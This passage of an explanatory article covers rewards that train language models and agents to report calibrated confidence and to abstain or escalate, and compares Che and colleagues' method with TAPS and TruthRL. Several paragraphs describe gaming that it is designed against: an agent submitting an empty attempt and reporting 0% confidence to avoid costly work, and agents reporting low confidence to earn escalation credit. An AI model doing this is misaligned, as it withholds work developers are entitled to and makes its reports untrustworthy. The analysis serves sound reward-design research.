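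Che and colleagues prevent this by adding a reward for a correct answer. These are the average totals for an honest model:

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | With 1 point for being right | With 2 points for being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 60% | 0.76 | 1.36 | 1.96 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

A weight above 1 provably makes every increase in accuracy worthwhile. At exactly 1, a model with no chance of being right gains almost nothing from a tiny improvement, so training can get stuck there.

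For agents, a weight barely above 1 may be too low because work takes time. Suppose careful work would raise the chance of fixing a bug from 0% to 20%, but the reward deducts 0.1 for computing time. With a weight of 1.1, the work raises the expected reward by only 0.06 before the deduction, so the agent does better by making a token attempt and reporting a 0% chance of success. With a weight of 2, the increase is 0.24, which exceeds the deduction. Requiring an attempt doesn't prevent avoidance if the agent can submit an empty one.

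### Results and limits of confidence reports

Che and colleagues trained language models with a weight of 2 on the same mixture of factual questions that had caused abstention collapse. In three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The average squared error of the confidence reports fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run of the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a squared error of 0.05.

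However, the confidence reports may not be very useful for picking out individual mistakes. If a model is right 69% of the time and reports 69% confidence on every question, its average squared error is 0.21. If it is right 94% of the time and always reports 94%, the error is 0.06. If the published accuracy and error figures cover the same questions, the trained models' reports had about the same error as these constant ones. An accurate average isn't enough for a developer who has to decide whether to trust a particular patch.

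The confidence estimates also came from a small linear function applied to the models' internal activations, not from anything the models wrote. Che and colleagues note that this training has not been tested with written confidence reports. They cite evidence that a model's stated confidence tracks how committed it is to an answer more than whether the answer is correct.

The reward should distinguish between low confidence reports, because the model needs to learn the difference between 10% and 40% even if it hands off the task in both cases today. Che and colleagues simulated a reward that was constant for every report below the escalation threshold. Training then had no effect on reports in that range, the learned confidence drifted to the threshold, and the resulting decisions were never better than with the full Brier score.

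In practice, an agent can't always attempt an action before reporting its confidence. If the payment agent sends 3,000 wrong refunds and then reports 60% confidence, the report comes too late. It can practise in a simulated shop during training, but in the real one it must report before sending anything. The method may allow this, since the researchers read the confidence from the model's state after it had seen the question but before it answered. But the simulated shop may lack the faults that cause trouble in the real one, and then the agent's confidence would be too high.

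### Deciding when to escalate after training

The main advantage of a separate confidence report is that developers can change the threshold without retraining. Using the break-even formula with the real handoff value *h*, the same payment agent could follow different rules in different situations:

| Situation | Harm of failure λ | Handoff value *h* | Escalate when confidence is below |
|---|---|---|---|
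| Test server, developer watching | 1 | −0.3 | 35% |
| Test server, developer asleep | 1 | −0.6 | 20% |
| Live refunds | 99 | −0.3 | 98.7% |

The agent's training reward doesn't depend on whether it escalates, so it has no reason to report low confidence to avoid work. That would change if developers later trained the agent on real use and gave it a fixed credit for escalated tasks. Reporting low confidence would then become another terminal ask.

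Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler version on factual questions. They first trained a model only for accuracy, giving it +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". A separate program then estimated how likely each answer was to be right and withheld answers whose estimate fell below a chosen threshold. They call the method TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select".

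They compared methods at the same coverage, because a model can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions. For example, a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right isn't necessarily better at abstaining than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second model might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident answers.

Across three models and three sets of questions, TAPS had an average error rate 1.5 points lower than *TruthRL* at the same coverage. It did better in 17 of 27 comparisons, so the lead is modest. It led two other methods for training models to abstain by more, 8.1 and 9.4 points.

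Zhang and colleagues also looked at why *TruthRL* beats a confidence threshold added to an untrained model. They measured the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. It was 84.3% for *TruthRL* and 59.5% for a threshold that used a simple confidence estimate based on the model's own word probabilities. The threshold reached 84.6% with a stronger estimate, based on how much several sampled answers disagreed in meaning. *TruthRL*'s remaining advantage was that its training had also made the model better at answering. This suggests that a model can learn to answer well without also learning to abstain, as long as something else can estimate its confidence.

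Accuracy training often made the model's confidence signals less reliable, so the researchers refitted the estimator to the trained model. If a developer updates a coding agent but keeps the old estimator, the same threshold could mean something different.

For agents, the estimator would have to judge a whole series of edits, commands and test results, which these experiments didn't test. Its estimate also doesn't identify what information is missing. If the payment agent has guessed the rounding rule, a good estimator might give the patch a 50% chance of being correct, and the patch would go to the developer, but she would still have to work out that the doubt concerns the bank contract. The agent must be able to ask her about the contract while it works, so that the threshold applies only to the doubt that remains after her reply.
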